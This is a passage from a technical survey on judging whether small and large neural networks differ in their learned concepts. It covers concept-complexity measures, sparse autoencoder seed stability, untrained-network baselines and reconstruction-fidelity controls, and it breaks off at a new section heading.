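Fel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet to an accuracy of 78.9 per cent. They used non-negative factorisation to extract 10,000 concepts, ten per class, from the last layer before the output. When they replaced the activations with their reconstruction from these concepts, the network made the same prediction more than 99 per cent of the time, so the concepts missed little that affects the output.

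They calculated K on 20,000 images, grouped similar concepts into 150 clusters and looked closely at 30 of them. Besides sky and watermarks, the simple clusters included sea, grass, lines and blurred backgrounds. Many clusters of medium complexity showed people, although ImageNet has no class for them. The clusters for ears, curves, insect legs and whiskers were complex.

Each block in a ResNet adds the result of its computation to its input. The path that carries the input past this computation is called a residual connection. Fel and colleagues used CKA to compare the activations on the residual and computation paths with the final coefficients of the 100 simplest and the 100 most complex concepts. Beyond the third block, the residual connections already carried nearly all the information about the simple concepts, while the complex ones developed gradually on both paths. VGG-16 has no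 residual connections and must pass every simple concept through all its layers, so the same concept could have a different K in VGG-16 for that reason alone.

Simple concepts also tended to appear earlier in training. The correlation between K and how long a concept took to become decodable was nearly 0.5, so K accounts for about a quarter of the variation in timing.

By the end of training, more complex concepts were less important to the output on average, a pattern that was absent after the first pass through the data. The average complexity (K) of all concepts rose quickly and then levelled off, while the K of the most important 1 per cent fell. Fel and colleagues interpret this fall as the network moving its important concepts to earlier layers. But they extracted a new set of concepts at each stage, so the fall may also mean that different, simpler concepts became important.

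Although the complex concepts had low importance, performance dropped noticeably when Fel and colleagues removed the most complex ones step by step. This suggests that many of them contribute little individually but a good deal together. An explanation that shows only the most important concepts will therefore tend to make a network look more basic than it is. If an analyst keeps the 10 most important concepts for one network and the 100 most important for another, the first may look more basic only because its list is shorter.

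It is best to report both the plain average of K, which describes the concepts a network has available, and an average weighted by importance, which better describes the concepts it relies on. If two concepts have K values of 0.2 and 0.8 and importance shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the plain average is 0.50 and the weighted average is 0.26.

The study examined a single network, so it can't show whether small networks have simpler concepts than large ones.

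### Why K is not comparable across depths

Suppose that a probe predicts a concept perfectly from the third block on and not at all before that. K then depends on how many blocks follow:

| Blocks in the network | Blocks where the probe succeeds | K | K × number of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 16 | 14 | 0.125 | 2 |

The concept becomes available at the same block in all three networks, but K is four times as high in the 4-block network as in the 16-block one. A deeper network can therefore seem to use more basic concepts because it has more layers after they become available. K can also hide a real difference. If the concept became available only at the ninth block of the 16-block network, K would be 0.5, the same as in the 4-block network, although the concept took eight blocks of preparation instead of two.

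Multiplying K by the number of blocks, as in the last column, gives the number of blocks before the concept is available. This is a reasonable correction for comparing ResNet-50 with ResNet-101, which consist of the same kind of block. It works less well for comparing a ResNet with a transformer, because their blocks do different amounts of computation.

Layer width can also distort K, because a probe on a wider layer fits more by chance. Scoring the probes on images they weren't trained on prevents this, as it does for RSVC's regression.

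The problem with depth affects published comparisons of language models. In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on every layer of nine Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen models, using tasks such as judging whether a statement about a city is true or whether a film review is positive. Where probe accuracy rose strongly across the layers, it usually levelled off at an earlier relative depth in the larger models of a family. Jin and colleagues conclude that larger models grasp concepts earlier.

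The larger models mostly have more layers, so a given layer has a lower relative depth in them. Gemma-2B has 18 layers and Gemma-7B has 28. If accuracy levelled off at layer 9 in both, the relative depth would be 0.50 in Gemma-2B and 0.32 in Gemma-7B. Jin and colleagues attribute irregular results on one dataset of film reviews to unequal layer counts. The fairest comparisons in their set are between Qwen-0.5B and Qwen-1.8B, with 24 layers each, and between Qwen-4B and Qwen-14B, with 40 each. Their finding that larger models reach a higher peak accuracy does not depend on relative depth.

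### Using a shared reference network

One remedy is to score both networks' concepts in a third network. The analyst runs the same images through all three networks and calculates every concept's K from the third network's layers. This puts all the scores on one scale, and the depths of the two original networks no longer affect them.

The drawback is that K now measures how hard the concepts are for the reference network. If the reference never represents a concept, no layer predicts it and K is close to 1, however simple the concept is in its own network. An ImageNet classifier, for example, would probably give a high K to the SigLIP concept that responds to both star shapes and the printed word "star", because classifying ImageNet images rarely requires reading text. The comparison may also be biased towards the network that the reference resembles more. A ResNet reference could make another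 ResNet's concepts look simpler than a transformer's, and using one of the two compared networks as the reference would make this bias worse.

An analyst can reduce this problem by repeating the calculation with a second reference of a different architecture and trusting only differences that have the same direction with both references. Concepts that even the reference's last layer predicts poorly should be listed separately, because a K near 1 could mean either that they are complex or that the reference has not learned them.

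### Training data and the balance of shape and texture

On the human scale, a network's training data can matter more than how it is built. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) estimated how many units in a layer represent shape, meaning an object's outline, and how many represent texture. They repainted photographs with five textures, then paired versions of the same photograph, which share only shape, and different photographs with the same texture, which share only texture. The more strongly a unit's activations correlate across the same-shape pairs, the more it adds to the shape estimate. The texture estimate is calculated the same way from the same-texture pairs.

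Islam and colleagues compared networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs with networks trained on stylised ones, in which the texture no longer helps to identify the object:

| Network | Training images | Shape units | Texture units | Shape as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 349 | 692 | 34% |
| ResNet-152 | Ordinary | 371 | 661 | 36% |
| AlexNet | Ordinary | 729 | 1,299 | 36% |
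| VGG-16 | Ordinary | 710 | 1,321 | 35% |
| ResNet-50 | Stylised | 536 | 477 | 53% |
| AlexNet | Stylised | 1,119 | 870 | 56% |
| VGG-16 | Stylised | 1,090 | 879 | 55% |

Among the networks trained on ordinary photographs, the share for shape differs by only about 2 percentage points, even between a ResNet and one three times as deep. AlexNet and VGG-16 have higher counts because the layer tested has twice as many units. Training on stylised images raises the shape share by about 20 points in all three architectures. The many texture detectors that Network Dissection found in older self-supervised networks fit this pattern, since nearly all shared AlexNet's architecture.

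Architecture matters more if it restricts how much of the image each unit receives. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 in which each unit receives a patch at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. Their share for shape was 25 or 26 per cent. Two networks that use self-attention instead of convolution had 28 and 39 per cent. This whole range is still narrower than the shift from stylised training. That shift is not permanent, since a ResNet-50 trained on stylised and ordinary images and then fine-tuned on ordinary ones had a share of only 37 per cent.

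The real change may be smaller than 20 points, because Islam and colleagues made the test images with the same repainting algorithm as the stylised training images. They also trained a small read-out network to outline objects from a ResNet-50's frozen activations. On ordinary photographs, the outlines overlapped the true ones by an average of 79.8 per cent when the ResNet-50 had been trained on ordinary images and 76.4 per cent when it had been trained on stylised ones, so having more shape units did not make the outlines more accurate. In a similar test on stylised photographs, the figures were 45.7 and 60.3 per cent.

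### Complexity as the amount of context needed

Cheng, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy of Visual Concepts in DNNs*, define complexity by how much of an image has to be visible before two parts of it affect the output together. They cover some patches of the image and record the network's score v for a class. For two patches i and j and a set S of other visible patches, the joint effect is

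Δ = v(S, i, j) − v(S, i) − v(S, j) + v(S)

Suppose a network's score for "bird" is 0.1 with only the patches in S visible, 0.3 with the beak added, 0.2 with the eye added and 0.9 with both. The joint effect Δ is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the beak and the eye together add 0.5 more to the score than the sum of their separate contributions. The number of patches in S is the order of the interaction. Averaging Δ over many sets of the same size shows how strongly the two patches interact at that order. Low-order interactions appear when few other patches are visible, while high-order ones appear only when most of the image is visible.

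Cheng and colleagues sorted ImageNet pictures by the strength of their high-order interactions and found both textures and shapes at each end:

| | Weak high-order interactions | Strong high-order interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | Rape blossoms, stone walls | Red-breasted merganser on the sea |
| Shape | Mountain bikes, rocking chairs | Hourglasses, irons |

The network recognises a stone wall from any small piece of it, but it needs both the bird and the surrounding water to recognise the merganser, a kind of duck. A network with many texture concepts therefore does not necessarily rely only on small details.

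Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that order is an imperfect measure of complexity. A high-order interaction involves nearly the whole image, but it can also be described simply, as the effect of removing a few pixels from the complete image.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, measured interactions in convolutional networks, vision transformers, language transformers such as BERT, and several other types. In nearly all of them, low and high orders were strong and middle orders were weak. The researchers attribute this to the number of possible contexts. In an image of 12 patches, an interaction between two patches has one possible context at order 0 (none of the other ten patches) and one at order 10 (all ten), but 252 at order 5 (any five of the ten). The training signal for a middle order is spread over all these contexts, which may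 conflict. Their formula gives an expected strength of 1 for order 0, about 0.03 for order 5 and 0.09 for order 10.

Deng and colleagues had to assume far fewer patches than the images had, which weakens the support provided by the match between formula and measurements. The measure also averages over contexts before taking the magnitude, so a pair of patches that raises the score in half of the contexts and lowers it in the rest can average near zero, even though the network uses the pair in every context.

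Very different architectures have the same profile, so a comparison of two networks has to look for smaller deviations from it. Training, however, can produce large deviations. Deng and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards or penalises chosen orders. Networks pushed towards low orders, and so towards more basic concepts, generalised better and were more robust to small image changes designed to cause errors. Those pushed towards high orders fitted the training data better and were better at representing structure.

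Cheng and colleagues came closest to testing size with this approach when they compared ResNet-18s of a quarter, the normal and four times the normal width. The wider networks had weaker interactions, but the effect of a given pair of patches was more consistent across contexts. They conclude that narrow networks learn many generic concepts that serve several classes, while wide ones learn a few that each point to a particular class. However, generic concepts are not necessarily low-order, and they do not report that narrow networks shift towards low orders. The difference in strength may also come from the scale of the networks' outputs, which this comparison did not correct for. The consistency measure is a ratio, so this scale does not affect it.

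Interaction order may also help predict which concepts two networks share. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) found that separately trained networks shared more of their low-order interactions than of their high-order ones. If that holds more widely, concepts found in only one network will tend to be those that combine many input variables.

### Language models of different size

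No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to show that small models use more basic concepts in general. The closest evidence concerns surface form and comes from the same Anthropic study that traced how a model produces the opposite of "small". The researchers translated paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese and recorded which dictionary entries were active anywhere in each version. For each pair of languages, they measured the overlap between the two sets of active entries by intersection over union, the ratio that Network Dissection uses for image regions. They used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline.

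Claude 3.5 Haiku shared a higher proportion of its concepts across languages than a smaller model did, especially between Chinese and the two European languages, which use a different script. Anthropic's summary of the work gives the proportion as more than twice that of the smaller model. The smaller model's concepts were thus more closely tied to a particular language, which makes them more basic in the sense that they are closer to surface form.

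Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the result depends on how finely each dictionary divides its concepts. A dictionary with one entry for "large" in every language gives a higher overlap than one with separate entries for English "large" and French "grand", even if the underlying activations are equally similar. The smaller model may also have learned from a different mix of languages. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on several mixtures and found highly similar concepts across languages, with language-specific processing in the later layers. This gives some reason to doubt that the mix alone explains the gap.

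The texts also have to be the same length for both models. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, report that the overlap rises as texts get longer. Because a longer text also gives irrelevant entries more chances to become active in both versions, they checked for an artefact by comparing single sentences from the beginning and the end of English and French paragraphs. Translated sentences overlapped more at the end of a paragraph than at the beginning, while unrelated sentences overlapped less. This is expected if the model builds up a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes the text. If irrelevant entries were the cause, the overlap should have been about the same at both ends of a paragraph for both translated and unrelated sentences.

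Other work gives little reason to expect larger models to have more abstract concepts as a rule. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that as the training data changed, the losses of a 37-million-parameter language model closely tracked those of a 760-million-parameter one. This is only indirect evidence, because the two models could reach similar losses with different concepts.

*Everyone Was Right* (2026) varied the width of small networks trained on artificial languages. Each language had three built-in components of known size: one common to a class of items, one specific to each item, and an interaction between them. Wider ReLU networks encoded more of the interaction. Wider purely linear networks encoded more of the item-specific component at the expense of the common one, while the interaction stayed small. By that measure, the wider linear networks were less abstract than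 the narrower ones.

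## Checking that a difference lies in the models and not in the method

Two explanations can differ because the models differ, but also because of chance in the extraction, chance in training, the architecture alone, or a dictionary that fits one model better than the other. Four controls help to separate these causes:

1. Repeat the extraction on one model. This catches differences that a new random seed would produce anyway.
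2. Retrain the model with another seed. This catches differences between individual training runs of the same design.
3. Explain an untrained network. This catches concepts that come from the input data or the architecture and not from learning.
4. Equalise the fidelity of the two explanations. This catches a model that looks simpler only because its explanation leaves more out.

The first control comes first because the others are judged against it. It is also best to fix all thresholds in advance, since an analyst who tries enough of them will probably find one at which the models differ. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, stored a timestamped record of its predictions, thresholds and scoring rules before training any of the networks for the final test.

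### Repeating the extraction on one model

SAEs trained from different random starting weights learn different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed and kept the model, data and data order the same. They paired the entries of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same entry in the other SAE, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

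In an SAE with about 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the entries were shared, compared with 42 per cent in one with 32,768 entries on Pythia 160M. Even among nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of an SAE's entries appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A concept's clear meaning is therefore not evidence that only one model has it.

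Suppose the dictionaries of two different models overlap by 27 per cent, and those from two runs on the same model overlap by only 30 per cent. The overlap between the different models is then only about 3 percentage points lower than identical models would give. Two runs on each model allow four comparisons between models and two within them, and the spread of these results gives a first idea of whether a 3-point difference could be chance.

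If repeated runs overlap more on one model than on the other, the geometric mean of the two within-model overlaps is the right benchmark for the overlap between models. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the probabilities that a run on model A or B finds concept i, and let every dictionary have D entries. On average, two runs on A then overlap by Σaᵢ²/D, two runs on B by Σbᵢ²/D, and a run on A with a run on B by Σaᵢbᵢ/D. The last of these cannot exceed the geometric mean of the other two. If the within-model overlaps are 30 per cent for A and 60 per cent for B, the average overlap between A and B can be at most √(0.3 × 0.6), or about 42 per cent.

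An analyst has to use the same matching rule to measure the overlap between models and the overlap between repeated runs. Directions from different models can't be compared by cosine similarity, so an analyst who matches the models by how strongly their coefficients correlate should match the repeated runs that way too.

The yardstick also has to come from the set-up in question, because it varies enormously. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained a dictionary of only 15 entries five times, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared seeds at three dictionary sizes:

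| Model | Dictionary entries | Shared between runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-7B | 15 | 93.3% | *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* |
| Gemini | 512 | 91.8% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |
| Gemini | 4,096 | 87.0% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |
| Gemini | 32,768 | 54.5% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% | Paulo and Belrose |
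| Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | 30% | Paulo and Belrose |

The matching rules differ somewhat, but within each study the overlap falls as the dictionary grows. So if the analyst gives the wider network a larger dictionary, its concepts will seem more idiosyncratic for that reason alone. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) proposes that researchers routinely report a consistency score for repeated runs, the average similarity of the matched entries. The score also needs a baseline, because the best matches between random directions have a similarity above zero. *PhysSAE* gets one by matching two random dictionaries of the same size.

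The method can also make the overlap between models look too high. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that SAEs trained with different seeds on the same language model shared 1.1 to 3.9 per cent of their entries, while SAEs for the original model and a lightly pruned copy shared 50 to 80 per cent. The comparisons with pruned models used seed 0 as their reference, so the SAEs probably started from the same weights and stayed close to them. The paper instead treats the gap as evidence that the features survive pruning, but a pruned copy can hardly resemble the original more than the original resembles itself. Paulo and Belrose warn of the same problem with Gemma Scope, a widely used collection of SAEs that all started from one seed.

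Some differences are larger than the variation between seeds. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) trained separate SAEs on image and text activations and compared entries that were active together. The average cosine distance was 0.17 between two image SAEs or two text SAEs, and 0.56 between an image SAE and a text SAE. When both entries in a pair were among the most stable 5 per cent, the distance between image and text was about 0.27. Instability may therefore account for part of the original gap, though the most stable entries may also differ from the rest in other ways.

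### Stable and unstable concepts

Dictionaries with a low overlap can still contain entries that recur in almost every training run. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each entry recurred (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, June 2026). About 52 per cent of the entries were stable, meaning they had a match in at least 95 per cent of the other runs. About 10 per cent were unstable, with a match in at most 5 per cent.

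Removing the stable entries damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number compensated for unstable entries being less frequent. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of automatic descriptions of unstable entries, compared with 11 per cent for stable entries, whose descriptions more often referred to phrases or grammatical roles.

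The unstable entries were also less random than they seemed, because together they spanned nearly the same subspace from run to run, even though individual entries rarely recurred. For example, one dictionary might cover a plane with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and another with (−1, 0), (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87). No direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any direction in the other, so none match, yet both dictionaries can reconstruct every point in the plane.

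Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this instability with artificial data in which 80 concepts had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a common plane. The 80 recurred in nearly every run, but the 20 recurred in only about a quarter. A shared subspace is therefore enough to cause instability, though it may not cause all the instability in real models.

One remedy is to compare only the dictionary entries that recur in most runs on their own model. But unstable entries are active less often (on 0.18 per cent of tokens, against 0.44 per cent for stable ones), so this filter may remove a rare concept that really is exclusive to one model. Another remedy is to predict each concept from the other model's raw activations, as RSVC does. The result then doesn't depend on how a second dictionary happened to divide a subspace, but the analyst should still repeat the extraction that produced the concepts.

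Changing the extraction method can also reduce instability. With about the same number of active entries, SAEs with a sparsity penalty had only 0.3 per cent unstable entries but explained 83 per cent of the variance instead of 89. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8 per cent. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation of the coefficients for each input. This improved dictionary consistency by 17.6 per cent and coefficient consistency by 35.9 per cent compared with the average of six types of SAE.

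### Retraining the model

Repeating the extraction on the same activations measures only how much the dictionary depends on chance. Retraining the model with another seed changes the activations and shows how much two models differ when their size, architecture, data and objective are the same.

This variation can be large even if the models behave alike. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) compared two transformers trained from different seeds. The directions in which the two models computed their concepts were no more similar than chance, although their read-outs agreed closely (R² = 0.81). Two models of the same design therefore need to be matched by their behaviour on common inputs, just as two models of different designs do.

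Suppose that an analyst wants to know whether size matters and obtains these overlaps:

| Comparison | What differs | Overlap if size matters little | Overlap if size matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, two extractions | Extraction seed | 30% | 30% |
| Small model and a retrained copy | Also the training seed | 24% | 24% |
| Small model and large model | Also the size | 23% | 12% |

In both cases, the small and large models overlap less than two extractions from the same model do, so both cases would pass the first control. But in the first case, retraining accounts for 6 of the 7 missing percentage points, so only the second case leaves a substantial difference that size could explain. The comparison needs at least one retrained copy, and several copies of each size would show how much the figures vary.

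Kondapaneni and colleagues' comparison of two DINO bird classifiers is only a partial example, because both models started from the same pretrained weights and the new seed affected only the fine-tuning. Their similarity of 0.89 would probably have been even lower with retraining from scratch. RSVC's same-model baseline doesn't replace this control, because it uses a single trained network.

Retraining a model with billions of parameters is usually too expensive, but an analyst can retrain the smaller models in a family and check whether the variation between copies shrinks or grows with size. If no copies are retrained, a finding applies only to the two models compared, not to small and large models in general.

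### Explaining an untrained network

An SAE can extract plausible concepts even from an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model described what activated each SAE entry, and the researchers scored the description by how well it picked out the tokens on which the entry was active.

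Trained and random networks often had similar description scores and reconstruction errors. Trained networks had a clearer advantage among the smallest models than among the largest. Description scores rose with model size in both groups, possibly because the larger models had larger SAEs. A higher description score for a large model is therefore not evidence that it has learned clearer concepts than a small one.

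Part of the explanation may be that text is already made up of sparse concepts, and a random network preserves this structure. If an input is the sum uW of a few directions, multiplying it by a random matrix R gives u(WR), which changes the directions but not the sparse coefficients u. An SAE can then recover a concept such as "the word 'bank'" from a network that does nothing useful with the word.

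Heap and colleagues could tell trained networks from random ones by the entropy of each entry's activity over tokens, which is higher when the activity is spread more widely over different tokens. In trained networks the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later concepts are more abstract. In random networks it generally stayed lower. But high entropy alone is weak evidence of abstract concepts, because when the researchers replaced the input to a trained network with noise, entropy was high throughout even though the descriptions scored close to chance.

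*SAEBench* includes a similar comparison for Pythia-1B. Linear probes on the raw activations were right 94 per cent of the time for the trained network and 84 per cent for the untrained one. Most of what a probe can read from the trained network is thus readable without any training. Together with a comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues of a trained and a random GPT-2, these results suggest which measures can serve as a control:

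| Measure | Separates trained from random networks? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of automatic descriptions | Barely, in many cases | Heap and colleagues; *SAEBench* |
| Variety of tokens that activate an entry | Yes, especially in later layers | Heap and colleagues |
| Classifying texts from a few SAE entries | Yes | *SAEBench* |
| Correcting a biased classifier by removing a few entries | Yes | *SAEBench* |
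| Disrupting the probe for one class but not the others | Reversed: the random network scores higher | *SAEBench* |
| Recurrence of entries across SAE seeds | Yes, sharply | Gerasimov and colleagues |

The result is probably reversed because the measure records changes in probe accuracy, and the probes on the random network are less accurate to begin with. *SAEBench* warns that its measures were built to compare SAEs on one model, not to compare different models.

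Each architecture needs its own untrained baseline. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) measured how much the nearest neighbours of the same inputs overlap between networks. Among untrained image models, the average overlap was 0.83 between two copies of one architecture and about 0.54 between architectures from different families. Some of the difference between a ResNet and a transformer may therefore exist before training. But the paper also found that training moves every network far from its starting point, so one cannot simply subtract the untrained difference from the trained one.

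A related control keeps the trained network and randomises the dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) held part of an SAE at or near its random starting values while training the rest. On language models, these SAEs scored about the same as fully trained ones on description quality (0.87 against 0.90), finding known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's output (0.73 against 0.72). A difference of 0.03 between two models on such a score is therefore no larger than the difference between a fully trained dictionary and a partly random one.

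### Equalising reconstruction error

Even with good baselines, a model can look simpler because its dictionary explains less of its variance. Suppose two models have the same seven concepts, which account for 40, 25, 15, 10, 5, 3 and 2 per cent of the variance. A dictionary that explains 80 per cent of the variance in the first model may contain only the first three concepts, while one that explains 95 per cent in the second needs five. The second model then seems to have two concepts that the first lacks.

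To prevent this, the analyst can train several SAEs of the same type on each model, with different dictionary sizes, and compare the models at an error that both reach. Repeating the comparison at a second error level is useful because dictionary size also affects the count in other ways. If the models' ranking changes between the two levels, it is weak evidence of a difference between the models.

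SAEs with the same reconstruction error can recover very different numbers of concepts. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known concepts, some of them far more frequent than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the concepts, nearly all of them frequent ones. The fourth, which keeps the K largest coefficients for each input, recovered 43 per cent. An analyst who used one type for the small model and another for the large one could find a fivefold difference in the number of concepts even if both models had the same ones.

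Another measure of fidelity is how much worse the model predicts when the reconstruction replaces its activations. *SAEBench* expresses this as the share of the loss recovered:

(H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H)

H is the original model's prediction loss, H* is the loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is the loss with the activations set to zero. If these are 3.00, 3.35 and 10.00, the score is 6.65/7.00 = 0.95. If a second model has the same H and H* but an H₀ of only 6.50, the score is 3.15/3.50 = 0.90. The second SAE scores lower although it also raises the loss by 0.35, so it is safer to report the increase in loss as well.

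### Checking whether the concepts reproduce the output

A dictionary may reconstruct the activations well even when the explanation shown to people, a few concepts with importance scores, does not account for the output. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) tested this at the final layer of image models in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. They multiplied the amount of each concept by its importance, added up the products for each class and compared the sums with the network's actual scores.

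One of their error measures is half the sum of the absolute differences between the network's class probabilities and the explanation's. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the explanation gives 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the error is (0.3 + 0.15 + 0.15)/2 = 0.3. Both give the first class the highest probability, so the error would be zero if the measure only compared the predicted classes.

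Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures by gradually randomising a perfect explanation. With random importance scores, the explanation still matched the network's predicted class 97.5 per cent of the time, but the error in the probabilities rose from 0 to 0.86. Two older measures failed the test. One ignores the importance scores, so it still rated the explanation as perfect. The other, which trains an extra network to interpret the concepts, rated completely random concepts above the perfect ones.

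They then tested existing methods on a ResNet-50 with five concepts per class. These are four of the seven:

| Method | Picks the network's class | Error in the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| SAE | 99.2% | 0.195 |

Some of these errors may reflect the test more than the concepts. Not all importance scores are designed as weights that add up to the class scores, so a difference in scaling could count as unfaithfulness. The test also doesn't apply to intermediate layers, where the path from concepts to output is not linear. When comparing two networks, the test is mainly useful for checking that a method explains both about equally well. If the error is 0.2 for one and 0.6 for the other, a comparison of their five most important concepts is unfair. Adding concepts may not close the gap, since doing so hardly improved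 several methods.

### Massive activations

Explanations with equal reconstruction errors can also differ in fidelity. In many transformers, a few units take extremely large values, called massive activations, on a few tokens. As a result, most of the variance in a layer can lie along a single direction, the first principal component. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, November 2026) showed that this distorts both the reconstruction error and the ranking of concepts by importance.

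SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so nearly all of the error lies outside it. If the direction holds a share w of the variance, then

error outside the direction ≈ reported error / (1 − w)

If two SAEs each leave 1 per cent of the variance unexplained, and w is 0.70 in the first model and 0.98 in the second, the error outside the dominant direction is about 3 per cent in the first and 50 per cent in the second. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an SAE explained 99.96 per cent of all variance but left 33 per cent unexplained outside the dominant direction. The problem also affects image models. For DINOv2-base, the reported error was 1.3 per cent, but the error outside the dominant direction was 34 per cent. The gap between the two errors almost disappeared in versions of DINOv2 with register tokens, which are extra positions where the network can store such values.

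In GPT-2, the most important entries were less likely than random ones to recur in another run: 47 of the top 50 had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. A small example shows how an entry can look important without recurring. If the dominant direction is (1, 0) and the activations are (10, 0), a dictionary can rebuild them as 10 × (1, 0), or as 6.25 × (0.8, 0.6) + 6.25 × (0.8, −0.6). In the second version, the parts outside the dominant direction cancel. Removing the first entry leaves (5, −3.75), and the −3.75 disturbs the rest of the network. Removing the second leaves +3.75 instead, so both entries look important, although another run may use a different pair.

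This result and the finding that stable entries carry most of the signal concern different parts of the dictionary, so they need not conflict. The entries that jointly rebuild the dominant direction make up only about 1 per cent of the dictionary. Across whole dictionaries, Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and recurrence. The confound most affects comparisons based on the top 50 concepts. About 90 per cent of these concepts recurred between runs in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 6 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B, so a top-50 comparison of the two models would mostly measure the confound.

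Delisle and Tan's main solution is to subtract the dominant direction, train the SAE on the remainder and add the direction back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the recurrence rate of the top 50 entries from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. For an existing SAE, the analyst can instead exclude from the ranking every entry whose squared cosine similarity with the dominant direction is 0.01 or more. This removes at most 4 per cent of the active entries and raised recurrence to 77.5–96 per cent. Recurrence in crosscoders also rose, from 3–4 to 83–93 per cent. But across the whole dictionary, recurrence stayed between 44 and 68 per cent, so the first control is still needed.

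### Choosing the next test

| Result seen | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Two models overlap about as much as two extractions from one model | Seed dependence of the extraction | Compare only entries that recur in most runs, or predict concepts from raw activations |
| Two models overlap more than two extractions from one model | Both SAEs started from the same seed | Repeat with a different seed for every SAE |
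| Two models differ about as much as retrained copies of one model | Chance in training | Train more copies of each size |
| Untrained versions of the networks differ in the same way | Architecture, layer width or input data | Use a measure that separates trained from random networks |
| The model with fewer concepts also has the higher reconstruction error | Unequal fidelity | Count again at equal error, with the same type of SAE |
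| Errors are equal, but the most important concepts change between runs | Massive activations | Remove the dominant direction and recompute errors and rankings |
| The concepts predict the right class but not the other class scores | Unfaithful explanation | Try another method on both models and compare the errors in the probabilities |
| The difference survives all these controls | A real difference between the models | Remove or replace the concept and see whether the output changes |

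## What explanations can and cannot show about the richness of a representation

Even if a small network's explanation still has fewer or simpler concepts than a large one's after all these controls, the small network may not have less representational richness, meaning how many distinctions between inputs a representation makes available to later computation. One way to test the inference from explanation to richness is to change a network without changing what it computes, and see whether the explanation changes.

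### Rotating a layer

Write a network as g(f(x)), where f computes the activations of one layer and g is everything after it. A rotation Q turns the axes of the activation space but preserves all lengths and angles, and its transpose Qᵀ turns them back. If the layer holds Qf(x) instead of f(x), and the rest of the network becomes g′(r) = g(Qᵀr), then

g′(Qf(x)) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))

The output is the same for every input, but the individual units now respond to different things. Here is a layer with a wheel unit and a grass unit, before and after a rotation by 45 degrees:

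| Image | Wheel unit | Grass unit | New unit 1 | New unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a road | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Meadow | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Car on grass | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither new unit detects wheels on its own, but subtracting the second from the first and dividing by 1.41 gives back the old wheel unit, so a linear probe can detect wheels as well as before.

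When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the number of unique detectors found by Network Dissection fell by 80 per cent. Smaller rotations reduced it less. Zhou and colleagues tested whether a network can learn to use a rotated layer without being given the inverse rotation. They took an AlexNet that recognised places with 50.3 per cent accuracy, froze its lower layers, and reset and retrained its upper layers. Accuracy rose to 51.9 per cent with the original activations and 51.7 per cent with rotated ones.

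A low number of unique detectors therefore does not imply a poor representation. The count depends on whether concepts line up with single units, which does not affect the information available to a later layer. Random rotations are artificial, though, and the count might still be a fair guide to richness if training lined up concepts with units equally well in every network. The effect of batch normalisation on AlexNet's count gives reason to doubt that training does this.

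### Widening and pruning

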